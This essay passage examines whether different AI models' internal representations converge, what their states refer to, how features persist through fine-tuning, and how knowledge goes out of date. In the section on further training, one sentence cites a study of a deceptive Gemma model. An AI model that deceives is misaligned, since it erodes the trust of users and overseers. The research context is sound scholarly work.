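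Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) make a similar criticism in *From Plato to Aristotle*, where they rank kinds of agreement from weak to strong. The original hypothesis is a claim about the strongest kind, but the evidence for it is shared neighbours, which is close to the weakest. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) points out that Gröger and colleagues separated relations from distances only among near neighbours, so it is unclear how to interpret the weaker agreement on the whole arrangement. The paper therefore measures relations and distances separately at both scales.

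### The same neighbours with different referents

Suppose one model learned only from British text and another only from American text. In both, the nearest neighbours of "football" might be "stadium", "league", "coach" and "fans". The word would then get a perfect neighbour score, although one model's state is about soccer and the other's is about American football. Adding "quarterback" and "offside trap" to the comparison would probably expose the difference, but in other cases there may be no words that do so. People on Putnam's two planets could write identical text about different liquids. The permutation objection also applies to any pattern of relations, however detailed.

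The models also agreed to some extent about *The Little Prince*, a story whose main character doesn't exist, so agreement between models doesn't require their states to be about something real.

Huh and colleagues can reply that real data don't come from permuted worlds. Pictures and captions of Paris have similar structure because both come from Paris, and this common cause explains well why models trained on each would agree. But *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) objects that the hypothesis lacks a criterion for what fixes a representation's content, so it risks mistaking chance correlations for representation. The common cause could supply that criterion, but only when combined with a causal-historical or functional account. The matching geometry would then be evidence of reference but wouldn't constitute it.

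*The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that models' activations align but rejects the appeal to reality. It argues that the statistical model of reality Huh and colleagues describe isn't a representation, so representations can't converge on it. This objection seems to me partly about wording, since Huh and colleagues could say that models converge on similar representations *of* the statistics of events in the world.

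Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026) point out in *Xeno-Interpretability* that two models could converge on a distinction that no human concept expresses. Researchers could then show that the models share an internal state, and show what it does, without being able to say what it refers to.

### Before and after further training

Suppose a developer trains a finished model further on hospital records, and researchers want to know which features the new version kept, altered or added. They could train one autoencoder on each version and look for features without a partner. But when two autoencoders were trained on the same version of Llama 3 8B, 70 per cent of features had no partner. If 75 per cent have no partner after the hospital training, only the extra 5 points are evidence that the model changed.

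A single dictionary for both versions avoids much of this problem. Li mentions work by Thasarathan and colleagues, who trained one autoencoder on several vision models together so that its features correspond from the start. For two versions of one language model, each feature could have a direction in the old activations and another in the new ones. These numbers are invented:

| Feature | Length in old version | Length in new version | Cosine | Result |
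|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris, France | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.98 | Kept |
| Discharge | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.45 | Altered |
| A hospital's code for one ward | 0.0 | 1.0 | – | Added |

The two versions' directions can be compared by cosine because the new version started with the old one's axes. A changed direction shows only that the internal state carrying the concept has changed, so researchers would still have to check what each version uses that state for. The feature for the ward code may also have existed weakly in the old version, since a penalty on total strength can push a short direction to zero and make a weak feature look absent.

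Further training can change the overall arrangement of a model's activations. Huh and colleagues compared vision models with language models and found that CLIP, which was trained to match pictures with captions, had activations arranged more like the language models' than the other vision models did. The similarity fell after CLIP was trained further to sort pictures into fixed categories, presumably because that narrower task requires fewer of the distinctions found in captions. But a single similarity score can't show which features CLIP kept.

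Information can also survive when further training changes a model's answers, as Jayabahu's deceptive Gemma and Sturgeon and colleagues' role-playing models suggested. This fits a proposal by Marks, Lindsey and Olah, which Pierucci and colleagues describe, that initial training teaches a model to imitate many characters and later training selects and refines one of them. If the proposal is right, we would expect most features to survive, including those for cities and people, while the model's tendency to use them changed.

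None of these experiments followed a named place or person through an update. Researchers could do so by taking the neurons that Yona and colleagues found for particular entities and repeating the tests on a later version of the model. If suppressing the old Paris neuron still removed facts about the French city, and activating it still restored them, the new version would be using the same neuron to represent the same city. If the neuron now affected facts about Lamar County instead, it might have a new function, depending on what the further training had rewarded.

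### A new prime minister

A model's answers can also become outdated without any change to its weights. Suppose the training text ends in March, when Ana Ruiz is a country's prime minister, and Tom Berg replaces her in June. One user asks "Who is the current prime minister?" in May, and another asks the same question in September. If neither context contains a date or any news, the activations are identical. The answer "Ana Ruiz" is right in May but wrong in September.

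The name refers to the same woman in both months, even though the facts about her change. "The current prime minister" works more like "I" or "here", because its meaning stays the same but it refers to Ruiz in May and Berg in September.

A model that answers "Ana Ruiz" in September has an outdated belief, at least in the loose sense that it links Ruiz with an office she no longer holds. Its states for Ruiz and for the office can still refer to the right things, with only the link between them out of date. That link can cause other errors, though. If a user asks where the prime minister was born, the model may give Ruiz's birthplace instead of the current prime minister's.

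Researchers could separate the belief from the referent by stating in the context that Berg has replaced Ruiz as prime minister. Suppose the model already describes Ruiz as a former surgeon who was born in a port. If it then called her the former prime minister, still described her as a former surgeon, and did not describe Berg as one, that would show it had corrected a belief about Ruiz. If it transferred her birthplace and career to Berg, it would have been treating "Ruiz" and "the prime minister" as interchangeable, and it would be unclear whether the state referred to Ruiz or to whoever is prime minister.

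The simplest descriptive account has trouble with this case. Suppose the model's state for Ruiz has a weight of 0.6 on "is prime minister", 0.25 on "was born in the port" and 0.15 on "was a surgeon". In May, Ruiz fits all three descriptions. In September, Berg scores 0.6 and Ruiz 0.4, so the state would now be about Berg, although nothing in the model had changed. That seems wrong for the same reason it seems wrong to say that "Gödel" refers to Schmidt in Kripke's story. A defender could add a date to the description, as in "was prime minister in March", which Ruiz still fits. But then the account depends on whether the model's associations include dates.

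On the causal-historical account, the state for Ruiz is still about her because the text that formed it was about her. Text about "the prime minister" leads back to a series of people, which is good reason to think that a state formed by that phrase is about the office rather than any one of them.

The functional account leaves open what "current" meant during training. The text covered many governments, so predicting it would have favoured a state that tracks whoever held the office *when the text was written*. If the state has that function, the September answer is a misrepresentation, like the magnet of a northern bacterium in southern water. The model may be unable to avoid this without a date in the context. Researchers could add a date and check whether the model stops naming Ruiz with confidence. Even a model that handles dates perfectly can't name Berg unless someone tells it about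 him or it guesses.

Names can change too. Kazakhstan renamed its capital from Astana to Nur-Sultan in 2019 and changed it back in 2022. A model trained on text from 2018 could have a state that represents the city well but isn't activated by "Nur-Sultan". Once a user explains the new name, the model can connect it to the old state, and everything it learned about the city in training still applies.

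People may also start using an old word for something new after a model is trained. In 2019 "corona" commonly meant a brand of beer or the outer atmosphere of the sun, and by the middle of 2020 it also meant a disease. If a user in 2021 tells a model from 2019 "I've got corona", the word refers to the disease, but the model has no state for that disease. It might activate its state for the beer and reply about beer. That state still refers to the beer, and the model's beliefs about beer may all be true. But people now use the word differently, and the model can learn this only from its context or from further training.
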